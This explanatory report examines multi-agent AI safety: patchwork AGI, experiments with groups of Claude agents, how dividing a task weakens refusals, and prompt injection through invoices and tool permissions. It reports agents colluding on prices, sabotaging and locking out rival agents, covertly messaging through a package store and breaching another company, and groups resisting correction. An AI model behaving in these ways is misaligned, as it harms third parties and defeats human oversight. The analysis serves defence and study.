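Ngo doubted that complex work can be divided cleanly among services. To write his reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Cognition later had much the same problem with its coding agents. Ngo also expected many services to need the same mental abilities, which would make it cheaper to build one system that had them all and could learn new jobs quickly. In his report, Drexler argues instead that the best way to build broad ability is to combine components trained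 in depth for particular tasks.

Developments in models have mostly supported Ngo's view. Companies now use the same general model to hold conversations, write software and read invoices, and specialisation survives mainly in the roles, tools and permissions around it. Drexler's outside controls still apply to a fleet built this way, but his argument about mutual checks is weaker because copies of one model are about as similar as agents can be.

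Ngo also objected that a collection of services could itself behave like an agent. Some service has to choose and combine the others for each unfamiliar task, which takes broad knowledge and long-range planning. If that overseer has a goal, it can use every other service to pursue it. Competition also gives companies a reason to remove people from the process. A chief executive who cannot improve on an AI's strategy only adds delay, and the company might then give the whole system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer from bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether such a design could compete.

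### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, cite Drexler's model as a precedent but concentrate on its dangers. They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis, and it has three main steps:

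1. *Complementary skills.* Agents are good at different things because they have different models, tools and surrounding software. To write a financial report, one agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to find trends, and an orchestrator combines the results.
2. *Communication standards.* Protocols such as MCP and A2A let agents find these skills and pass work to whichever agent has them, including agents that other organisations built.
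3. *Falling costs.* While connecting agents is expensive, the network stays sparse. As the cost falls, companies replace more human work with agents, and the network gains more skills and more links between them.

A network of narrow agents could gain general ability slowly, or suddenly if somebody introduces an orchestrator that is much better at assigning work. Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would notice, because developers test individual agents and no single developer is responsible for the network.

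The financial report is a weak illustration because its agents differ mainly in their tools. One general agent with search, a document reader and a way to run code could attempt the whole report. Supporting the hypothesis would require cases, across a very wide range of work, where the group can do something that no single agent could do even with all the tools. The paper gives no measurements of this.

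Its proposed safeguards form four layers.

| Layer | Examples | Difficulty the proposal acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Market rules | Separation from the open internet, identities tied to legal owners, tamper-proof logs, deposits that misbehaving agents lose, automatic halts | Agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve their actions |
| Standards for each agent | Resistance to attack, a reliable off switch, a closed environment to run in | Strict containment of an individual agent may be impossible |
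| Monitoring | Live risk indicators, independent human overseers, searches for clusters of agents that are becoming a centre of ability | Agents may learn to stay just below known thresholds |
| Regulation | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements | It is hard to trace a harm to the responsible agents, and someone could capture the central controls |

Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can watch and regulate what passes between agents but cannot easily inspect one model's reasoning. They offer no experiment comparing the two, and say many of their proposed measures still need development. The layers of safeguards they propose protect well only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. If each of four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, one in 10,000 gets through when the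 failures are independent, but one in ten gets through when all the layers miss the same events.

### When a team exceeds its best member

An economic model from Google DeepMind sets out more exactly when a group can do what no member can. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give each worker, human or AI, a score for each task skill and a separate score for coordination. In their main example the tasks are coding and writing, and a team's competence is

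L = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*),

where *a* and *b* are the team's average scores for the two skills. This is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either skill is low. A coder with scores of 9 and 1 has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with 1 and 9. Together they average 5 and 5, which gives a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this effect mosaic intelligence.

Mixing agents helps only if they have different strengths and the job is limited by the weakest skill. If the score were an ordinary average of the skills, the coder alone would already score 5 and the writer would add nothing. Mixing identical copies doesn't help either, because their average is the same as each copy. A general agent that scored 4 on both skills would beat either specialist alone but lose to the pair, while one that scored 6 on both would also beat the pair.

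Coordination determines how large a team can usefully grow. In the example, output per worker peaks at a team size of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1, where *c* is the team's average coordination score. The best size is 6 when *c* is 0.75 and 34 when *c* is 0.95. When *c* is above 1, a larger team always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues chose these formulas for illustration and say their results are not forecasts. They think current AI coordinates poorly, and cite an interview in which the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown credited coordination between agents with less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs.

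The model gives little reason to expect new abilities from mixing skills when a company runs one general AI model in five roles. But it does support one of the worries about patchwork AGI, which is that better coordination could make a fleet much more capable without changing any agent's score on individual tasks. A company that tracked only those scores would miss the change.

### Groups of Claude agents

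Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments with groups of agents that run on its Claude models. Only one experiment included a planted bad actor, so the failures in the others arose without an attacker.

Two of the experiments tested whether agents could work together. In one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a shared forum, peer review and a separate agent to judge the findings. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 with 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were outside the code that the independent agents were told to search. Within that code, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token, so the result is poor evidence that the group had a new ability. But only 12 flaws appeared on both lists,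 so testing only the independent agents would have missed most of what the group could find.

In one experiment, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Every game was bad, whether the agents chose their own teams, received set roles or worked under a "CEO" agent. Agents using the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, made conflicting changes and then abandoned many of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

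Other failures occurred because the agents behaved alike. In an early run of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. This did no harm in itself, but the same tendency caused trouble when agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a turn as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

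Similar agents also colluded, as Drexler's conditions would suggest. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a market where each tried to maximise its own profit and all had the same costs. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. The second result counts against the idea that a network is governable because its interactions are visible, since an overseer would have found no agreement to read.

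Two experiments tested how agents judge what others tell them. In the first, an agent chose between options such as travel routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle work out which scout was lying. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. In the second, four honest agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and they could identify the right one only by sharing facts that a single agent held. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so in this case dividing the information among several agents made the decision worse.

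In one experiment, Anthropic gave three agents the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own code as a rival's. Across 120 runs per model, 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after an agent had locked the others out, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

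These agents had narrow assignments but broad permissions, including administrator rights on the machine they were fighting over. Without those rights, they could not have locked anyone out. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a narrow role does not confine an agent's behaviour, but it provides little evidence about agents with narrow permissions.

### From limited agents to a limited fleet

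A fleet can do whatever any member can do, plus whatever its members can achieve by combining their actions. A limit on every agent therefore limits the fleet only if the agents can't get around it together. If no agent in the invoice company can reach the payroll system or obtain access to it, the fleet cannot change anyone's salary, however many messages the agents exchange. But the fleet can still both read a stranger's email and send money, because the orchestrator connects the agent that reads email with the agent that sends money.

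Limits on quantity fail more simply, because they apply to each agent separately. If each payment agent may send £5,000 a day and the company runs ten copies, the fleet can send £50,000 a day. The job queue flooded for the same reason, since no single agent made all 2.4 million requests.

Isolation between agents can fail because of an overlooked connection. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking cybersecurity tests, supposedly cut off from one another. As Imas and colleagues recount, the agents found a shared store of software packages, turned it into a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds that agents used methods others had posted, and that at least one cited its peers' participation as a reason to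 continue. He also notes that OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and was using models with weakened refusals, so the incident is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use. The agents that found the board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

A group of well-behaved agents won't necessarily behave well. Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents which each accept human correction can form a group that does not. He also expects copies of a model to fail together when they face the same misleading situation, and recommends monitoring them with a model from a different family, because a monitor from the same family may share their fault.

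This doesn't make a general agent the safer choice. The general agent in the invoice company already has every tool and the stranger's email in one place, so it needs no unexpected channel to combine them. Anthropic's test with divided facts compared groups with a single agent, but only on how often they chose correctly. The July incident offers no comparison with a general agent, so this evidence can't settle which design causes less harm. It does show that a company has to apply its limits to all its agents together. For example, a daily cap on payments protects the invoice company if the bank applies it to the company's account, whichever agent asks and however many copies are running.

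## How dividing a task affects the refusal of harmful requests

Limits on access can't stop a harmful request that needs only the tools a fleet already has. Suppose an employee asks the invoice fleet to pay £15,000 to a friend's firm for work it never did, in instalments below the payment agent's limit. The firm is on file as a supplier, and every agent has permission to do its part. The remaining safeguard is that developers train models to refuse requests they recognise as harmful. A general agent that reads the whole request might refuse it, but the fleet's payment agent sees only an instruction to pay a known supplier an ordinary amount.

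*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measures how much dividing a task among agents affects refusal. The attacker is the user, who types a harmful request but cannot change the models or the software. Instructions that reach an agent through a web page or another agent are a different threat. Each specialist agent has a narrow role and a narrow set of tools, but every agent in a team runs on the same general model.

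### Three environments and 13 designs

The researchers adapted three existing tests for single agents, and added ordinary tasks to each so that they could also measure useful work:

- *Browser*: 100 harmful tasks, such as phishing and fraud, and 42 ordinary ones. The agents click, fill in forms, scroll and open pages.
- *Code*: 160 requests for malicious programs and 50 ordinary programming tasks.
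- *Desktop*: 44 harmful tasks, such as harassment and forging identity documents, and 50 ordinary ones. The agents work from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard.

One of the 13 designs is a single agent with every tool. Three others pair an orchestrator with one executor, which receives a general plan, a detailed plan or one action at a time. Another three put two, three or four specialists under an orchestrator. With four specialists, each browser agent can take one kind of action, while the code agents design, write, review and test code. Two more designs, a chain and a mesh, connect four specialists without an orchestrator. The last four modify the mesh and the orchestrator design with four specialists so that agents can also see either their own earlier reasoning or everything that every agent has done and reasoned.

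A language model judge classified each attempt by its outcome: the system refused during planning, refused during execution (after one agent had handed work to another), took some harmful action without reaching the goal, or completed the harmful task.

### Results with GPT-4o

The table gives the results for GPT-4o, the study's main model, in the nine designs without extra memory. All figures are percentages of tasks.

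| Design | Browser: refused in planning | Browser: harmful task completed | Browser: ordinary task success | Code: harmful task completed | Code: ordinary task success | Desktop: harmful task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75.0 | 10.0 | 92.9 | 9.4 | 58.0 | 4.5 |
| One executor, general plan | 94.0 | 5.0 | 83.3 | 14.4 | 60.0 | 2.3 |
| One executor, detailed plan | 90.0 | 5.0 | 92.9 | 23.1 | 56.0 | 4.5 |
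| One executor, one action at a time | 82.0 | 3.0 | 92.9 | 25.0 | 70.0 | 2.3 |
| Star, two specialists | 40.0 | 38.0 | 95.2 | 25.6 | 42.0 | 4.5 |
| Star, three specialists | 43.0 | 27.0 | 97.6 | 23.8 | 38.0 | 6.8 |
| Star, four specialists | 45.0 | 31.0 | 97.6 | 17.5 | 48.0 | 9.1 |
| Chain, four specialists | 53.0 | 16.0 | 95.2 | 42.5 | 56.0 | 15.9 |
| Mesh, four specialists | 78.0 | 7.0 | 81.0 | 20.6 | 54.0 | 13.6 |

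In the browser, adding one executor halved the number of completed harmful tasks, but adding two specialists nearly quadrupled it. The team with two specialists also completed one more of the 42 ordinary tasks than the single agent did, so a company that tested only ordinary tasks would not detect the increase in harmful ones.

In the code tests, every team completed more harmful tasks than the single agent. The chain completed the most, at 42.5%, and its refusals in planning fell to 8.1%, from 84.4% for the single agent. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the sequence of design, writing, review and testing resembles normal engineering, so a malicious request reaches the later agents as an ordinary specification. The specialists in the star teams refused between 32% and 39% of requests after the orchestrator had passed them on. These teams were also worse at ordinary programming, whereas in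 the browser tests safety fell without any loss of performance.

The mesh was relatively safe in the browser, where it completed 7% of harmful tasks. Each agent in a mesh can see the goal, so each has a chance to refuse. The browser mesh was the worst team at ordinary tasks, but sharing all the agents' records raised its success rate on them from 81.0% to 97.6%, while harmful completions rose only from 7% to 8%. For code, though, the mesh completed harmful tasks about twice as often as the single agent, and no topology was the safest in all three environments.

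### Where the refusal is lost

Hagag and colleagues' main explanation is that dividing a task splits up the harmful intent. In the star arrangement, the software starts each specialist with an empty record, so the specialist reads only the instruction the orchestrator has just written. In one browser task, the user wanted an email that impersonated a vendor to obtain confidential project details. The single agent refused, but in the team with four specialists, one agent filled in the email form and another clicked send. Neither action looks harmful by itself, and no specialist had enough information to judge the whole task.

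This explanation is incomplete because the orchestrator had the whole request. It even composed the deceptive email that the form-filling agent typed in. The large fall in planning refusals means that the orchestrator let many requests through before any specialist could refuse them.

Two other browser results suggest that missing context is only part of the problem. An orchestrator that gave a single executor one action at a time completed just 3% of harmful tasks, although the instructions it sent were also small fragments. When the four specialists in the star could see everything the team had done and reasoned, harmful completions rose from 31% to 33%.

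*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on the mechanism. Its 300 desktop tasks start with an innocent request, such as forwarding a document, and the harm comes from something in the task itself, such as passwords in that document. For 43 of the tasks, the researchers gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet, working alone, either the user's original instruction or the full list of subtasks that an orchestrator had written from it. Sonnet caused harm in 27.9% of tasks with the original instruction and 79.1% with the list, even though it could see every subtask. When Sonnet's own attempt to reconstruct the user's aim from the list was used as the instruction, the figure was 86.1%. The orchestrator's rewriting had apparently removed the details that would have prompted a refusal. The researchers had picked tasks that Sonnet alone had refused and the team of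 agents had not, so the gap would probably be smaller on a typical set.

Ding and colleagues also found that refusals depended on the size of the subtasks. On 80 tasks, an orchestrator that split the work into up to ten small subtasks refused 5 times, while one that wrote a single large subtask refused 15 times. The orchestrator seems to recognise harm more easily when it writes out a complete plan. This fits GPT-4o's high refusal rates in the browser when it planned for one executor, but not its code results, where planning refusals fell even with one executor.

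Dividing a task probably reduces refusals in two ways. The orchestrator refuses less often when its job is to assign small steps to specialists, and the neutral instructions it writes then give the specialists little reason to refuse. Nobody has yet properly separated these causes. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) compares requests that an attacker has already worded as routine work with steps that a planner wrote, but does not establish how often planners reword harmful requests without being led to. In a later summary of their paper *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag and colleagues say they lack a coherent theory of why the effects differ so much between environments.

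Sharing memory between agents has no consistent effect either. When agents went from private records to fully shared ones, GPT-4o's rate of harmful completions rose in four of six comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in one. The fall was in the mesh in the code tests, from 20.6% to 15.0%. Three of the four rises amount to only one or two tasks. The largest was in the star in the code tests, from 17.5% to 23.8%.

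### How much depends on the model

Hagag and colleagues repeated the browser tests with five more models. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that each completed.

| Model | Single agent | One executor, general plan | Two specialists | Four specialists | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
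| GPT-4o | 10 | 5 | 38 | 31 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 21 | 40 | 37 | 20 |
| Llama 70B | 27 | 29 | 42 | 35 | 36 |

GPT-5.4 completed no more than 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any design, while Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, completed 9% alone and 40% with two specialists. Qwen3-VL and GPT-4o were about equally safe alone, but using a single executor had opposite effects on them. A company therefore can't predict how a model will behave in a team from its refusal rate as a single agent. In the code tests, GPT-5.4 refused nearly everything. Its worst result was in the chain, where it completed two of 160 tasks.

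Counting only completed tasks understates the risk from the stronger models. With one executor and a detailed plan, GPT-5.4 completed 3% of the harmful browser tasks but took at least one harmful action in another 25%. As a single agent, it completed none and took a harmful action in 3%. A fleet that processes invoices could already have made a payment before it stopped partway through a fraud.

Hagag and colleagues attribute the differences between models to safety training, which is plausible, although they did not vary the training separately. A model that strongly refuses openly harmful requests may still cause harm when a request looks innocent. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of Ding and colleagues' full set of tasks when it worked alone, and in 92.7% when it worked in a team with GPT-5 as orchestrator. The rate was still about 91% with Sonnet in both roles, so the use of GPT-5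 doesn't explain the rise. The step limit might explain some of it, because the team could take up to 25 steps and the single agent 15. All these rates are high partly because the researchers counted a task as harmful if any of three runs caused harm.

A fleet that gives its subtasks to cheap models has the further problem that those models may be less safe. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested a different threat, forged records, and traced the harm to the weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than to delegation by Claude Opus 5.

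### Sample sizes, desktop scores and old models

The specialist effect in the browser is too large to be chance. With 100 tasks, a measured rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 5% to 17%, and a measured rate of 38% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 29% to 48%. The apparent benefits of the mesh and of a single executor are much less certain, because they come from differences of only three and five tasks. Errors by the automated judge add to the uncertainty. After a first round of corrections, the researchers rechecked a tenth of the remaining records and disagreed with 7% of the judgements. They corrected those, but the unchecked records probably contain similar errors.

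The desktop results are weak evidence. GPT-4o completed two harmful tasks alone (4.5%), four with four specialists (9.1%) and seven in the chain (15.9%). It also completed only one of the 50 ordinary desktop tasks alone and none in any team, so it may have failed at harmful tasks because it could barely use the desktop, though Hagag and colleagues point out that the harmful tasks were often simpler. GPT-5.4 was better at desktop work, but its success on ordinary tasks fell from 42% alone to 22% with four specialists. Its harmful completions also fell, from five tasks to three, which may only mean that the team worked badly.

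GPT-4o dates from 2024, and OpenAI's top models are now newer than even GPT-5.4. The GPT-4o percentages are therefore a poor guide to a fleet that runs on a current leading model. The percentages for GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and Llama are more relevant to companies that choose older or open-weight models because they are cheaper.

### A partial replication and a contrary result

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, later reported browser tests with a larger Qwen model. Attack success for Qwen3-235B rose from 17% as a single agent to 36% in a star arrangement of agents. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 7 to 31 percentage points, so attack success fairly clearly rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain. This supports the original finding for a second Qwen model, but it isn't an independent replication.

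An earlier Microsoft Research study, *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025), partly points the other way. It also used GPT-4o, and it compared a single agent with teams built in widely used software frameworks. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that require tools, the single agent fully completed 57.3%, and four of the five teams completed between 19% and 29%. (The published figures for one of those four add up to 113%, so at least one is wrong.) On SafeArena, a set of harmful web tasks, the single agent completed 46%, and all four teams tested completed fewer. On two other benchmarks, however, three of the five teams completed more of the tasks than the single agent. On RedCode, which asks agents to run harmful code, the worst team completed 83.7%, against 62.5% for the single agent. On Agent Security Bench, which adds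 malicious instructions to an ordinary request, the worst team completed 99.0%, against 81.5%.

The lower figures on AgentHarm are mostly due to more refusals. The three teams with an orchestrator each refused at least 56% of the tasks immediately, compared with 36.4% for the single agent. An extra planning stage can evidently add a useful check, as it did for GPT-4o in the browser with one executor.

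Arora and colleagues also found fragmentation, mainly in Magentic-One, a framework whose orchestrator gives agents single actions such as opening a page. Some other failures were design faults. Magentic-One had no rule for stopping when its planner refused, so it still called the other agents. In other cases, a specialist refused and the orchestrator gave the job to another specialist, which did it. A few lines of ordinary code could make any refusal end the job, although one overcautious agent could then block harmless tasks.

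The stage at which a team of agents refuses also varies by model. When Arora and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a small Qwen model in Magentic-One, the planner stopped none of the AgentHarm tasks, but the other agents stopped 82%. On RedCode, the same agents carried out 99% of the tasks without any of them objecting. A company that moves to a cheaper model could lose a check at one stage and gain one at another, so it would need to retest the whole fleet.

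These studies are hard to reconcile because their designs differ in several ways. Yang and colleagues warn that changing the architecture often changes topology, shared information and authority together, and that the same architecture can raise risk with some models and roles and lower it with others. Arora and colleagues' frameworks had different prompts and planning methods. Hagag and colleagues' mesh, unlike their star, has no orchestrator and lets every agent see the goal. A better controlled test of fragmentation would keep the star and its specialists and change only whether each instruction includes the user's original request.

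### Adding safeguards

The agents in the original experiments had no safety instructions in their prompts and no monitor, so all refusals came from the models' training. A commercial fleet would normally have more protection.

The ORBIT tests show that simple safeguards can greatly reduce attack success. In the browser star with Qwen3-235B, adding safety instructions to the agents' prompts cut attack success from 36% to 7%. A monitor that checked each action separately cut it to 10%, and one that also remembered earlier actions cut it to 9%. All three rates are below the 17% for the single agent without safeguards. On the requests for malicious code, each of the three measures reduced success from 11.2% to zero. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, which Hagag and colleagues say probably makes the safeguards look more effective than they would against an attacker who adapts to them.

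The invoice company could start with safety instructions for every agent, since they cost almost nothing. It could also have the orchestrator list every payment before sending the first, because a monitor that checks the £15,000 total is more likely to flag it than a payment agent that handles one instalment. Neither measure guarantees a refusal, and the company would have to test the finished fleet with harmful requests to find out how often it refuses.

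## How tool permissions turn a hijacked agent into a breach

Strangers can't give the invoice company's agents orders the way employees can, but they can email the mailbox the agents read. If a model follows instructions hidden in an invoice, the sender gains some control over its agent. How much harm the sender can do depends on the agent's tools and permissions, so "narrow" here refers to those.

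### From an email to a bank transfer

Suppose the company uses a general agent, and an attacker emails it an invoice with hidden instructions to pay the attacker's account. The agent opens the invoice and, if the injection works, its model writes a request for the transfer. The software around the model sends the request to the bank with the company's credential (a password, key or token that shows who is asking). The credential is valid, so the bank sends the money.

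The attacker never has to learn the credential. Even the model may not see it, because the software can attach it after the model writes the request. Monteiro points out in *When AI hacks AI, the victims are still human* that the audit logs can also look routine, since the agent used an approved account and stayed within its permissions.

The agent's permissions still limit the attacker. If the credential allows payments only to suppliers on file, the bank will refuse a transfer to anyone else, even if the attacker fully controls the model.

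### The confused deputy

Computer scientists knew about this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, collected statistics on its own use. So that the compiler could save these statistics, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also contained the billing records.

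Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had one permission from Tymshare and another from the user, and it couldn't specify which it was using for a particular file. Checking the file name wouldn't have solved this. Some users had good reasons to write to other directories, and the home directory held other sensitive files, so the compiler would have needed a new rule whenever somebody added another sensitive file. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

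Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would have one capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not supply one to the compiler.

The general invoice agent is in a similar position to the compiler. A supplier has no right to decide where the company's money goes, but the supplier's invoice contains an account number, just as the user's command contained a file name. An agent that pays whatever account is printed on the invoice has the same flaw as the compiler, even without prompt injection. Injection makes the problem much worse, because the compiler could only write debugging output to the wrong place, while a hijacked agent can use any of its tools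 for any purpose its credentials allow.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article by the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for AI agents. In the invoice fleet, the payment agent could receive a reference to one approved ledger entry, with the payee and amount fixed, instead of an account number in a message. Text in an invoice could then no longer redirect a payment on its way to the bank. But if a false invoice caused the ledger agent to record a debt, the capability would be valid and the money would still go out, because recording debts is that agent's job.

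### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an agent risks letting an attacker steal data if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate externally. The last condition is easy to meet. A tool that loads an image from the web can leak data in the address it requests, and so can a link that the agent shows to a user.

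Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP service, which met all three conditions by itself. An attacker could post an issue (a public bug report) on a software project. An agent that read the issue could then open the user's private code and reveal it in a pull request (a proposed change to a project). According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

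Willison found that vendors usually fixed such flaws promptly by closing the route through which the data left. They can't do this for a customer who combines an email tool from one company with a database tool from another, since neither company controls the combination. He therefore advises users to avoid the combination altogether.

The general invoice agent meets all three conditions, and dividing its tools changes the picture as follows.

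| Agent | Private data | Content from strangers | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | Mailbox, supplier records, accounts | Invoices | Payments, plus email if its mailbox tool can send |
| Mail reader | Other suppliers' invoices | Invoices | None |
| Supplier-lookup agent | Supplier records | Names copied from invoices | None |
| Ledger agent | Orders and debts | Details copied from invoices | None |
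| Payment agent | Account details on file | Details copied from invoices | Payments |
| Orchestrator | Whatever the others report | The mail reader's report | Only by asking the payment agent |

A bank transfer can carry data out because it includes a short reference that the recipient can read. It is a poor channel for stealing data, especially if the recipient must be a supplier on file. An extra agent that answered suppliers' questions by email would give an attacker a much better one.

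No single agent in the fleet can both read strangers' emails directly and send something out. But the orchestrator connects these two abilities, and it also receives company data from the lookup and ledger agents. If the injected instruction is passed on in the mail reader's report, the fleet as a whole has the trifecta, even though its tools are well separated.

Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Text too small to notice on a web page made the main agent collect credentials and code from the user's workspace. A browser subagent then sent them to a malicious site. Dividing the work between two agents did not prevent the theft, because the first could direct the second.

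The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that reads content from strangers and has a payment tool can be tricked into paying a false invoice, even if it never sees anything confidential. For the invoice company, this failure costs more than a data leak, so passing Willison's test would be weak evidence of safety. A later guideline, the Rule of Two, also covers actions such as payments.

### How often injection works on late-2026 models

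Models resist injection much better than they used to, but no leading model resists it completely. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests 22 models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The company took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and inserted attacks based on those its researchers had found in real products. The attacks are designed to steal data, install ransomware or change systems without permission. All models ran at medium effort.

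| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.5% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The order of the top few models is uncertain because their margins overlap, but the gap between them and DeepSeek V4 Flash is far too large to be chance. This gap matters when designing a fleet because reading invoices is both the most obvious job for a cheap model and the job most exposed to strangers. A company that used DeepSeek V4 Flash to read its mail would be saving money on the agent that attackers can reach most easily.

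PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits from alarming results, and it emphasises how often its attacks succeed where those in other benchmarks fail. The rates are therefore best read as the chance that a well-made attack works once it reaches the agent, not as the share of ordinary emails that contain one.

According to Cross, OpenAI reported better results on 7 October 2026, with GPT-6 Sol 97.13% robust to indirect injection and 99.99% robust to direct injection. Indirect attacks thus succeeded 2.87% of the time, nearly 300 times as often as direct ones. The 97.13% score is not far above the 95% that some security products claim, which Willison called "very much a failing grade" by web security standards because an attacker can keep trying until something works.

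Other tests give very different numbers, mainly because researchers define the attack differently. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), of the software company StackOne, tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in June with AgentRedBench, a set of 215 scenarios across 24 business services such as Gmail and Salesforce. The scenarios leave it unclear what the user has authorised, and a language model generates the attacks as the test runs. Without added protection, between 32% and 81% of attacks succeeded.

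A public competition run by Gray Swan, a security company, is at the other extreme. In it, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to attack 13 older models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every failed experiment by every participant, and an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid what it had done. The 8,648 successes came at a roughly constant rate throughout the three weeks, so the participants were not running out of ideas.

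How easily an agent can be hijacked depends on its setting as well as its model. In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to hijack the model in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

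Buyers will struggle to compare models using the developers' own documents. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic published injection results for four settings, including repeated attempts in some of them, while OpenAI published one score for one setting and Google published none. Older public tests don't help much either. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) described the commonly used robustness tests as saturated, meaning that the company's latest models score too well on them for the results to be informative, so OpenAI trained a model to invent stronger attacks.

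### A hundred entry points

A fleet can give attackers more places to start. If each agent has a probability *p* of being compromised over some period, and the agents fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* agents is compromised is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1%, the chance is about 5% with five agents and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, with 100 agents. It first exceeds 50% at 69 agents.

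This calculation assumes that every agent is equally exposed. In the invoice fleet, only the mail reader opens strangers' emails, so going from one agent to five doesn't create five times as many ways for an attacker to get in. The assumption is much closer to true for a fleet of 100 agents that each read a different website or inbox.

The same formula applies to repeated attacks on a single agent. If a company receives five well-made malicious invoices and each succeeds at the rate PromptArmor measured, the chance that at least one works is 11% with Gemini 4 Carbon, 33% with GPT-6 Astra and 97% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Being the only target therefore doesn't protect a general agent.

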